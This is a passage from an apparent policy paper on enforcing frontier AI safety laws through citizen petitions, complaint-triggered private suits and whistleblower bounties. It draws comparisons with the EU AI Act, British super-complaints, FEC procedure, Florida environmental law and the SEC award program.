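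Article 90 lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's class of models with systemic risk, which carries extra duties. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the voting rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members must agree to an alert, which means at least 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled.

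After an alert, the AI Office may demand documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to act or explain why it didn't. It must inform a board of national representatives about any measures it does take. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer for it, which no ordinary petitioner can do. A state could improve on this design by requiring its attorney general to answer every alert in writing. Alerts would be rare and well informed, so this would add little work.

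The July amendments added something close to a duty to explain, though not for the duties on model providers in Articles 53 to 55. When the AI Office opens proceedings over certain AI systems it supervises and finds no grounds to rule against the company, it must close the case with a formal decision and publish the decision's main content. The rule doesn't apply to complaints that never lead to proceedings.

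### British super-complaints

British law imposes a stronger duty to answer complaints from a few trusted groups. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a minister can designate consumer bodies that may make a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the main competition regulator. The complaint must argue that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days saying what it will do, if anything, and why. Some industry regulators have similar duties.

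In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about the "loyalty penalty", the practice of charging long-standing customers more than new ones. The complaint covered mobile phones, broadband, home insurance, mortgages and savings accounts. The CMA responded in December, within the 90 days. It agreed that the problem was real, put the cost at about £4 billion a year across the five markets, and recommended action by the government and other regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority, which was already studying insurance prices, banned the practice in home and motor insurance from January 2022.

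The CMA had to publish a position within three months, but the ban took more than three years and covered only part of the complaint. Citizens Advice was also only partly responsible for the ban, because the insurance study was already under way. Still, the CMA had to give the subject a substantive response.

Super-complaints concern whole markets rather than one company's breach, which could make them useful for frontier AI. For example, several developers might use the same vague wording to decide when extra safeguards apply. An approved group could ask the attorney general how the office interprets that wording, and the answer would guide all the developers without anyone accusing them of breaking the law.

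The table compares these duties with what a California petitioner can expect today.

| Procedure | Who may use it | Deadline | Reasons | Court review of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, by default | Anyone | None fixed | Usually brief | Presumed unavailable |
| US union elections | Union members | 60 days | Yes | Mainly of the stated reasons |
| GDPR complaint | People whose data is at issue | Progress report within three months | Yes, for a binding decision | Full, except for the choice of remedy |
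| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | None | No duty | None in the article |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | None | No duty | None in the article |
| British super-complaint | Designated consumer bodies | 90 days | Yes, published | Ordinary judicial review |
| Letter to California's attorney general | Anyone | None | No duty | Very unlikely |

### The coalition petition on OpenAI

California's attorney general has already received a petition about a frontier developer, though not about SB 53. On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Rob Bonta the 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit parent's control of the business. The coalition argued that OpenAI held its assets in charitable trust, had for years failed to protect them, and would hand the remaining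 control to investors through the restructuring.

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate and to file a lawsuit that would halt the restructuring, establish and protect the full value of the charity's assets, and transfer those assets to one or more independent nonprofits. Its precedent was from the 1990s, when California regulators made nonprofit health providers that became businesses fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets.

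The coalition addressed its petition to the office's Public Inquiry Unit. Nothing obliged Bonta to answer it by a certain date, explain a refusal or defend one in court. He had a duty to supervise charities, but he could decide how to carry it out.

In May 2025, after discussions with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October Bonta cleared a revised restructuring under the binding agreement described earlier. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the business's directors and received a stake of about 26 percent.

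The coalition got part of what it wanted. The nonprofit kept formal control and received a stake worth more than $100 billion, but Bonta did not sue over the restructuring or make OpenAI transfer the assets to an independent charity. It's hard to tell how much the petition contributed, because Bonta's office had begun asking OpenAI about its plans before April, Delaware was conducting its own review, and Elon Musk was suing to stop the change.

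A duty to give reasons might not have changed the outcome, but it would have made Bonta address the coalition's best argument. The foundation meant to restrain OpenAI's business also owns a large share of it, so the foundation's wealth depends on the company's success. Bonta may have had a good answer, for instance that an independent charity would have had money but no say over safety, but the coalition had no legal means of making him give it.

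### Flooding, live investigations and empty reasons

Petitions take little effort to write, and AI models reduce that effort further. There are few large frontier developers, but any number of people can complain about each one. European authorities already face large numbers of complaints. In a case the CJEU decided in January 2025, one man had sent Austria's data-protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The court held that the number alone did not make them "excessive", and that the authority would have to show that he meant to abuse the system.

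A state should set a firmer threshold. The content rules in Article 89 are a good start because they require a petitioner to identify the provision, the facts and the connection between them, rather than simply send a newspaper article. The attorney general should also be able to answer similar petitions together and reject a repeat petition that adds nothing. If that isn't enough, the legislature could require full reasons only for petitions from approved groups and allow a short reply to everyone else.

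Litigation abuse is a smaller danger, because a petitioner can't collect a penalty or demand a settlement. But a competitor might still file a petition to get publicity or to make a rival spend money answering an investigator's questions. Making petitioners disclose their funding and business interests would help the attorney general spot such petitions without harming a competitor with a sound complaint.

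The duty to answer could also expose a live investigation. Bonta's office avoided that risk after the Midas Project's complaint by refusing to confirm or deny one. Letting the office delay its answer while it investigates wouldn't fully solve this, because a delay would reveal the investigation if the office otherwise had to answer promptly.

A long standard response period would better conceal whether an investigation is under way. If the attorney general normally answered every petition at the end of six months, nobody could infer anything from silence before then. An office that needed longer could explain why to a judge in private, and the judge could allow a fixed extension. Once the investigation ended, the attorney general would publish the reasons, leaving out trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. Petitioners would wait longer for answers in simple cases, and the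 office would need a separate power to warn the public about an urgent danger.

Empty reasons may be the hardest problem to fix. An attorney general who doesn't want to act can write that the office "has limited resources and has decided not to proceed", which would give a reviewing court little to examine. The statement is probably true, and even Justice Marshall thought more pressing problems would generally justify a refusal.

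Legislators can make such a letter harder to write by requiring it to say whether the office asked the developer for documents, how the office interprets the commitment at issue, and whether it believes a breach occurred. A judge should send back any letter that omits these answers. The answers would give other developers useful guidance, even if the office declines to sue for lack of staff.

Even a well-drafted petition law can't produce a case against the developer when the attorney general finds a probable breach but lacks the lawyers to pursue it. The watchdog that petitioned gets only an honest explanation, unless the legislature also lets the complaint proceed to a lawsuit.

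## Complaints that open a private suit if the enforcer fails to act

Some American statutes let a person sue an alleged violator, but only if they first complain to the public enforcer and the enforcer doesn't deal with the complaint in time. A sound complaint can then be pursued even when the enforcer has nobody to pursue it. Unlike a relator, who sues for the state, the complainant sues in their own name.

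### The campaign-finance procedure

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the federal rules on political money. It has six seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and it needs four votes to open an investigation. It alone can bring civil enforcement cases, with one exception. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that exception in *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc* (2024):

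1. Anyone who believes a violation has occurred may file a complaint. The FEC notifies the accused within 5 days and gives them 15 days to respond.
2. If the FEC dismisses the complaint, or hasn't acted on it after 120 days, the complainant may sue the FEC.
3. A judge decides whether the dismissal or delay was "contrary to law". Missing the 120 days isn't enough. The judge also considers such things as how credible the allegation is and what resources the FEC has.
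4. If the judge rules against the FEC, he or she may order it to conform with the ruling within 30 days.
5. If the FEC still doesn't conform, the complainant may sue the alleged violator.

This procedure is generous by federal standards, because under *Heckler v. Chaney* judges would normally presume that they can't review an enforcer's refusal to act. It is also slow, because the complainant must win one lawsuit before starting another.

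### Discretion, silence and secret votes

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, lost two cases that closed off much of the procedure. In 2018 and 2021 the D.C. Circuit held that judges could not review a dismissal if the commissioners who blocked an investigation had relied on prosecutorial discretion, an enforcer's freedom to choose which cases to bring. The court applied this rule in the 2021 case even though the commissioners had given mainly legal reasons and mentioned discretion only briefly. Unless a judge finds the dismissal contrary to law, the complainant cannot bring a private suit. In *FEC's failure to enforce the law must be able to be challenged*, CREW argues that Congress provided for judicial review and private suits in case the FEC proved unable or unwilling to do its job, and that these rulings have blocked both.

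Commissioners who give no reason for a dismissal are in a weaker position. In June 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the FEC acted unlawfully by dismissing a complaint against Donald Trump's campaign without a timely explanation, according to Campaign Legal Center's *End Citizens United v. FEC (Trump campaign)*. CREW (2026) has since argued in another case that reasons supplied later cannot justify a dismissal. A timely sentence about priorities may therefore protect a decision better than a long legal analysis added later.

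Commissioners who favoured enforcement found a way around the discretion rulings. Dismissing a complaint takes a majority, so they could keep it open by refusing to close the file. The FEC then kept its votes secret, and the complainant could sue over the delay. Judge Royce Lamberth describes the resulting dispute in *Campaign Legal Center v. Iowa Values*, a 2023 decision of the federal trial court in Washington. Three Republican commissioners accused their colleagues of keeping files open, and keeping the FEC out of court, to trigger private suits. One Democratic commissioner acknowledged the strategy but called it a justified response to bad-faith refusals to investigate.

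The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, tested the limits of such suits in two cases. It alleged that the groups 45Committee and Iowa Values had raised and spent money on elections without registering as political committees, which must disclose their finances.

| Step | 45Committee | Iowa Values |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the FEC | August 2018 | December 2019 |
| Suit against the FEC | March 2020 | June 2020 |
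| Court orders the FEC to act | November 2021, within 30 days | October 2020, within 90 days |
| FEC vote to investigate fails | December 2021, in time | January 2021, two weeks late |
| Suit against the group | April 2022 | February 2021 |
| Result | Court dismissed the suit in 2023 | Suit survived |

In both cases the FEC failed to appear in court and lost by default. In the 45Committee case, it then voted on whether to investigate. Three commissioners voted in favour, two voted against and one abstained, leaving the motion one vote short. A judge authorised the private suit without knowing about the vote, which became public only after the FEC closed its file in August 2022. The D.C. Circuit held that the vote counted as acting on the complaint. Even a unanimous vote against investigating would have counted, because the law entitled the Campaign Legal Center to a vote, not to a particular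 result. Six years after the complaint, no court had decided whether 45Committee broke the law. The trial judge in *Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission* (2023) had also rejected a private suit because of an undisclosed vote, but held that the FEC had acted unlawfully by hiding it.

The Iowa Values suit survived because the FEC voted 104 days after the court's order, missing both the statute's deadline and the judge's longer one. The Campaign Legal Center could then demand the group's internal records. Campaign Legal Center (2025) uses more than 4,000 pages of evidence to argue that Iowa Values was a secret campaign committee for Senator Joni Ernst. The Center filed its proposed conclusions of law (2025) that July, more than five years after its complaint.

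Those records are the best evidence for the staged design. The FEC never opened an investigation, yet a private group learned what happened inside the organisation. A watchdog with the same power over an AI developer could find out whether the company ran the tests it promised.

But even a complainant who wins the right to sue may have to keep defending it. The gun-safety group Giffords filed complaints with the FEC about the National Rifle Association (NRA), then sued the agency over them in 2019. In 2021 a judge found that the FEC had unreasonably delayed the complaints, which let Giffords sue NRA affiliates. The NRA was still trying to overturn that judgment in September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRA, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion*. The NRA and its supporters, including the federal government, say that commissioners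 "weaponized" the process. CREW replies that a commissioner who refuses to dismiss a complaint is exercising judgment in good faith.

### A commission that cannot vote

Since 1 May 2025 the FEC has lacked the quorum it needs to make decisions. In *Defendant Federal Election Commission's Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), its lawyers told a judge that it could neither authorise investigations nor defend itself against suits over delay. President Trump nominated two commissioners in February 2026, enough to restore the quorum if confirmed. But he told Republican lawmakers that he didn't think the Senate should approve anything until it had passed his voter-ID bill, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing*.

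The FEC still had only two members weeks before the November elections, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). By 2 December its members had been unable to meet on possible violations for 19 months, the longest such gap in half a century. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, adds that hundreds of political figures face pending cases and that the FEC will probably dismiss dozens of complaints.

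Private suits seem most useful when the public enforcer can't act. Lamberth held in the Iowa Values case that the deadline for obeying a court order runs whether or not the FEC has a quorum. In June 2025, eight weeks after the FEC lost the power to vote, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan's *Order* (2025) gave it 30 days to conform with her ruling that it had unlawfully dismissed a complaint.

A complainant whose case has stalled must prove that the delay was unlawful. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in August 2025 that the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) had paid for television ads from accounts reserved for other purposes, and sued the FEC six months later. The NRSC (2026) argues that an agency without a quorum can't have acted unreasonably, which Senate Majority PAC (2026) disputes. In another brief that month, the NRSC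 argued that the FEC had already taken an enforcement step when it sent a notification letter. The FEC lists no ruling in the advertising case.

If the NRSC is right about the quorum, complainants cannot sue privately whenever the FEC lacks the quorum to act. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes broad agency power, made a serious argument on the other side in its *Amicus Brief* during an earlier loss of quorum. It argued that a default judgment against the FEC would let a judge make decisions that belong to the executive.

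A state attorney general can't lose a quorum or deadlock with colleagues, but may well have no AI specialist available. A developer would then adapt the NRSC's argument and claim that the delay was reasonable because the office was understaffed. Legislators could avoid that dispute by letting the complainant sue once the deadline passes, whatever the reason for the delay.

### Florida's shorter route

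Florida's environmental law has worked roughly this way since 1971. Under section 403.412 of the *2025 Florida Statutes* (Florida Senate, 2025), a citizen who wants to stop a violation must first file a verified (sworn) complaint with the responsible agency, stating the facts and how the violation affects them. The agency sends a copy to the accused and has 30 days to take "appropriate action". If it doesn't, the citizen may sue the accused for an injunction without first suing the agency. *The Florida Attorney General*, a law-journal article, notes that even the attorney general has to file the complaint before suing.

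Several provisions protect defendants. A company that complies with a valid permit has a complete defence. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, except in cases about certain water-pollution permits, where the judge decides. A judge who doubts that the plaintiff could pay may require a bond. The attorney general's department can also join the suit to represent the state.

The section doesn't define "appropriate action", so a polluter could argue that a warning letter was enough. That argument resembles the one about the FEC's notification letter, and a frontier AI law should specify in advance whether such letters are enough.

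No state body appears to publish a count of how often Floridians use the procedure. Readers can look up court decisions on the section through Syfert's *Florida Statute 403.412*, a law firm's page, but even a complete list would miss every complaint that an agency resolved within 30 days. The procedure works best in those cases. Florida's legislators thought it useful enough to extend to citizen suits under the state's water law, through a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 373.136*, but none of this shows that the procedure has improved compliance.

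### A version for frontier AI

A frontier AI law could adopt Florida's single-lawsuit approach but define more strictly what counts as action by the attorney general. Anyone could file a sworn complaint identifying a duty and giving facts that suggest a breach. The attorney general would send it to the developer within 5 days, and the developer would have 15 days to respond, as in campaign finance law. After 60 days the complainant could sue the developer, unless the attorney general had already sued, reached a public settlement that fixed the problem, published a reasoned finding of no breach, or opened a formal investigation. Acknowledging the complaint or forwarding it to the developer would not block the suit.

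If the attorney general declined to act for lack of staff, a private suit could begin immediately. The CREW cases reached the opposite result, but this one makes more sense here. An office with no lawyers to spare for a plausible case loses little if someone else pays for it. The office might worry that a weak plaintiff would lose an important argument about what frameworks mean, so it should be able to join the case later, as in Florida.

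A finding of no breach is different, because the attorney general has considered the claim and rejected it. That finding should block the suit unless a judge rules it unreasonable. Without that check, an attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could block any suit by issuing a cursory finding.

An open investigation should block the suit for a limited time. The U.S. Code bars citizen suits over pipeline safety while a public enforcer "diligently is pursuing" a proceeding, but outsiders will struggle to judge an investigator's diligence. An AI law could instead block the suit for another 120 days after the first 60, and only if the office had demanded documents from the developer. A judge could extend the block once in private, as with petitions. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face, so 120 days would be tight but realistic.

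The complainant also has to know whether they can sue. In the 45Committee case, a secret vote defeated a suit that a judge had already authorised. The attorney general should therefore have to send the complainant a certificate stating whether anything blocks the suit and until when. If the office failed to send one, it could not later use a secret action to block the suit. The certificate might reveal a confidential investigation, so the law could require the complainant to keep it private, though some complainants would probably leak it.

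Standing may limit the cases that complainants can bring. Judge Lamberth let the Campaign Legal Center sue because Iowa Values had allegedly withheld information that the law required it to publish. A watchdog could make the same argument about a missing framework or transparency report. It would have more trouble suing over a skipped internal test, unless the developer had also left required information about the test out of a public report. State courts don't have to follow the federal standing rule, but some have similar rules of their own.

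The legislature would also have to decide who pays the legal fees. Florida's rule would deter weak claims, but it could bankrupt a small watchdog that lost to a frontier developer. A better rule would make a losing plaintiff pay only if the claim was frivolous. That would leave more room for litigation abuse, since the 60-day wait is no harder for a competitor than for a watchdog. An early hearing on the evidence, like the one suggested for qui tam suits, would reduce that risk.

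### When the wait outlasts the danger

Even these deadlines are slow for AI. Suppose the Midas Project had filed a sworn complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in mid-February 2026. It could have sued OpenAI in mid-April if the attorney general did nothing, but not until mid-August if he opened an investigation. The lawsuit would then have taken months or years. In the campaign-finance cases, the private suits came even later, about 14 months after the complaint for Iowa Values and more than three and a half years after it for 45Committee.

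The wait for the enforcer to act matters most when a model lacks a promised safeguard against serious misuse. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, a late court order may be useless, because nobody can recall the copies. The wait matters less when the dispute is over what a framework means, because a ruling can guide later releases.

Shorter deadlines would solve part of the problem. The federal surface-mining statute gives a state regulator ten days after a federal notice to get a violation corrected or show good cause for not doing so. Ten days would be enough to deal with a missing transparency report, but not to resolve a technical dispute about whether a model is dangerous.

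Legislators could let people sue without waiting in an emergency. Floridians who face immediate and irreparable harm can seek a temporary restraining order, a short emergency injunction, without first complaining to the agency. A federal conservation law also allows some immediate suits over imminent threats, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 16, §544m*.

A fast track for frontier AI should require direct evidence, such as a sworn statement from an employee or auditor, that a safeguard is missing and that waiting could contribute to a catastrophe. The complainant would notify the attorney general when filing, who would then have 72 hours to support the request, oppose it or take over the case. A judge could act sooner if the release was only hours away. The judge could order the developer to restore the safeguard, or to postpone a release for up to 14 days while it ran the missing test.

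Few outsiders could meet that standard, and a judge may hesitate to stop a release over a danger that experts dispute. A rival could also gain a great deal from a two-week delay, so the bar on competitors suggested for qui tam suits makes sense here too. Requiring a bond would discourage other abusive requests, but one large enough to cover the losses from a delayed launch would exclude almost every employee and nonprofit. The judge should be able to waive the bond when the attorney general supports the request.

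## Bounties for informants, paid through the state

Anyone seeking an emergency order against a developer will probably need sworn evidence from someone who works there, and most of the other designs are also more effective with an insider's help. A whistleblower bounty rewards that help with a share of any penalty the public enforcer collects.

An informant seeking a bounty doesn't have to sue the company, so they take on much less than a relator does, and they can often stay anonymous. The state is still the only party that can sue the company.

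### How the securities program works

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, runs the best-known program. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. An informant gives the SEC original information, meaning facts or analysis of their own. They must come forward before the SEC asks them about the subject.
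2. SEC staff decide whether to investigate. The informant may help by explaining complicated transactions or identifying witnesses and documents.
3. If the SEC brings a case and obtains sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice. People who think their tip led to the case can then claim an award.
4. The SEC makes a preliminary decision on each claim and then a final one. Successful claimants receive 10 to 30 percent, in total, of the money it collects.

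Under Dodd-Frank, a claimant can appeal an award decision to a federal appeals court within 30 days, but cannot challenge the size of an award that falls within that range.

The SEC raises an informant's percentage for important information and sustained help, and lowers it for taking part in the wrongdoing or waiting too long to report it. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less and nothing counts against the informant, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent. Awards under a frontier AI act would usually be far below $5 million, so a state that copied this rule would normally pay 30 percent.

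An informant can give valuable help and still receive no award. In one 2025 case, the SEC found that an informant had identified key witnesses and documents and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid no award because it had not yet collected any money.

### Tips, awards and denials

The SEC's tip totals are misleading, because two people have sent it thousands of tips each year. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* separates their tips from everyone else's for 2023 and 2024, and the SEC's report can be used to do the same for 2025. The award totals come from Sadoudi's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (2026).

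| Fiscal year | Tips from two people | Tips from everyone else | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 | $600 million |
| 2024 | about 14,000 | about 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | $60 million |

A single award of about $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, so some decline was likely. But the SEC has also denied many claims. In fiscal 2025 it granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so roughly one claimant in seven succeeded. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August, total payouts were slightly ahead of the previous year's, but the average award was at a historic low (Wang 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

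Claimants can also wait a long time for their money. The SEC's annual report doesn't give processing times, but its accounts suggest delays between award and payment. The SEC paid informants $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, so most of the money must have gone to people with awards from earlier years. Those people had already waited for an investigation, a case and a decision on their claim.

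Bad tips mainly burden the enforcer. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sift tens of thousands of tips. The paper argues that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. If companies expected fines whether or not they obeyed the law, they would have less reason to obey it.

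A state attorney general would receive far fewer tips about frontier AI but also have far fewer specialists to read them. Requiring informants to swear to their tips under penalty of perjury would discourage some false ones. Bounties, like petitions, raise less concern about litigation abuse than private suits do.

### Who reports, and why

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, more than twice the SEC's share. They exposed 41 percent in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

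Health care workers can often bring qui tam suits, so the difference between health care and other industries suggests that money encourages people to report fraud. It doesn't prove this, because health care differs from other industries in other ways and the sample leaves out undiscovered frauds. A qui tam relator can also continue a suit without the government, while an informant under a bounty program can't.

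Experiments also show that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment "crowds out" moral motives, making people who would have reported for free less willing to do so once money is involved.

It is harder to establish whether bounties deter misconduct. If an enforcer finds fewer violations after introducing a bounty, companies may be behaving better or hiding things from their own staff.

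For their own study of motives, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and spent up to three hours on each. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, but only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Money might have been the sole motive in only one case.

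More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent damaged their careers. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The sample is small and covers only famous people whose warnings got through, so it can't show what would have persuaded the colleagues who kept quiet. Still, the figures suggest that a reward works less as a motive than as compensation, since most of these people already wanted to report and were held back by the likely harm to themselves.

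### What AI employees have now

California, New York and Illinois do not set aside any of their frontier AI penalties for informants. The law instead offers employees some protection against retaliation.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. They can report a breach of the act or a danger to the public that meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed whom the act protects and weakened its safeguards.

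Other employees have to rely on general whistleblower laws. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that in most states these laws cover reports of lawbreaking but not warnings about a danger that is still legal. It names New York as the exception.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back and twice their lost pay. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill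 is better than California's act because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill counts a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so an employer could defend itself by citing almost any response. The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state law, so an engineer who reported that a developer had ignored its SB 53 framework would also need to show a federal violation or a serious danger.

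Congress has not acted quickly. In early August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as enacted, and it was a different bill. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still asking senators to consider whistleblower protections.

Even if the bill passes, it won't pay informants. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress typically offers awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. Without federal standards, there are no federal penalties to share with informants. The three states do have standards and penalties, so they could add a bounty now.

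Some AI employees may already qualify for an SEC award. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that Dodd-Frank can apply when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. An engineer might have a claim if they could show that such a company lied to investors about its safety tests, but showing only that it skipped a test would not be enough.

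### The bill on chip smuggling

Congress has come closer to paying for tips about AI hardware. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report breaches of U.S. export controls, such as the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). Passage was unanimous (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), and in June the bill was pending in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

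The bill's sponsors modelled it on the SEC's program. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines that the Commerce Department collected. The Senate's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), differs from the SEC's program in ways that would also suit frontier AI:

- It has no $1 million threshold. The House version does have one, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.
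- The department would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible. If it was, the department would have to open a formal investigation.
- Informants would get an update at least every 90 days, though the department could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether there was one.
- The department could stop taking tips from someone who had repeatedly sent ones that weren't credible.
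- Informants could report anonymously through a lawyer, although the department could ask for their identity before paying them.

A percentage award suits chip smuggling because the sums are large. Lawfare notes that several reported cases from 2024 involved shipments worth more than $100 million each. If the department collected a fine of $50 million in such a case, the informant would receive between $5 million and $15 million.

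### What a share of a state penalty is worth

The same percentages produce much smaller bounties under the state laws. The table applies those percentages to the maximum penalties, including those under the UCL. Its second row uses the 80 losses of control alleged in California's suit against OpenAI.

| Penalty | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, one violation: $2,500 | $250 | $750 |
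| UCL, 80 violations by each of two defendants: $400,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York or Illinois, one later violation: $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the SEC's program pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. If California copied the SEC's rule, a single violation could never lead to an award. The legislature would have to lower the threshold or drop it, as the Senate did for chips.

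An employee at a frontier developer may have far more to lose than $300,000. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A 30 percent bounty would replace $2 million only if the penalty were about $6.7 million, which in California would take at least seven violations at the maximum penalty.

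The award is also uncertain. If an employee thinks a tip has a one-in-five chance of leading to the maximum penalty for one violation, the expected award is $60,000. The $2 million also leaves out future pay. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few employees could expect that much, but it shows how costly a bad reputation could be in this industry.

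The company's control over its shares makes the threat worse. Sayidali and colleagues explain that employees of private AI companies often can't sell their equity except in sales the company organises. A company could therefore punish a suspected informant without firing them. It is unclear whether the federal bill's remedies would cover such a loss, and Sayidali and colleagues propose listing clawing back equity as a form of retaliation.

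An informant who stays anonymous may lose nothing, but if only five people knew that the company had skipped a test, it could quickly guess who reported it. A share of the penalty would probably appeal most to people with less to lose, such as contractors, junior staff, and former employees who have already sold their shares.

Many employees also believe their contracts forbid them to talk. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them. The SEC therefore treats imposing such an agreement as itself a violation, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. The federal AI bill would only stop a company from enforcing the agreement after someone had spoken. A state that wants its bounty to work should copy the SEC's rule,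 which would cost the state very little.

### Larger penalties or fixed awards

A legislature could increase the awards by raising the penalties. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for companies that retaliate against whistleblowers. If a state applied that cap to safety violations, a company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million, and an informant could receive up to $15 million. But California and New York have both just cut their maximum penalties, so an increase seems unlikely for now.

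A state could instead pay a fixed sum, say $1 million, for a tip that proves a serious breach. The amount could then reflect what the informant risked rather than what the developer paid. Virginia already has a Fraud and Abuse Whistle Blower Reward Fund, according to the General Assembly's *Annual Whistle Blower Report*. Illinois could pay awards from the attorney general's fund that receives its penalties. But no penalties will come in until the state wins a case, so the legislature would have to fund the first awards itself or charge large developers an annual fee.

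Beri and Baker warn that a reward should be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, a company and an employee could stage a violation, pay the fine and split what is left of the reward. A frontier developer is unlikely to risk its reputation for that, but an employee might stage a violation alone. For example, the engineer responsible for a safety test could skip it and then report the omission. A fund should refuse to pay anyone who caused the breach, unless a manager ordered them to do so.

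### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

A percentage award also gives informants a reason to wait until a violation has occurred before reporting it. Suppose an engineer learns on Monday that the company will release a model on Friday without the bioweapons test that its framework promises. If she tells the attorney general at once, someone from the office may call the company, which then delays the release and runs the test. This is the best outcome, but she gets nothing because the developer has broken no promise and owes no penalty. If she waits until the following Monday, the company will have committed a violation, and she might receive $300,000.

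The SEC discourages informants from waiting to report by cutting awards for unreasonable delay. That works for a fraud that lasts several years, but an enforcer could hardly prove that someone delayed a report by a week for the money.

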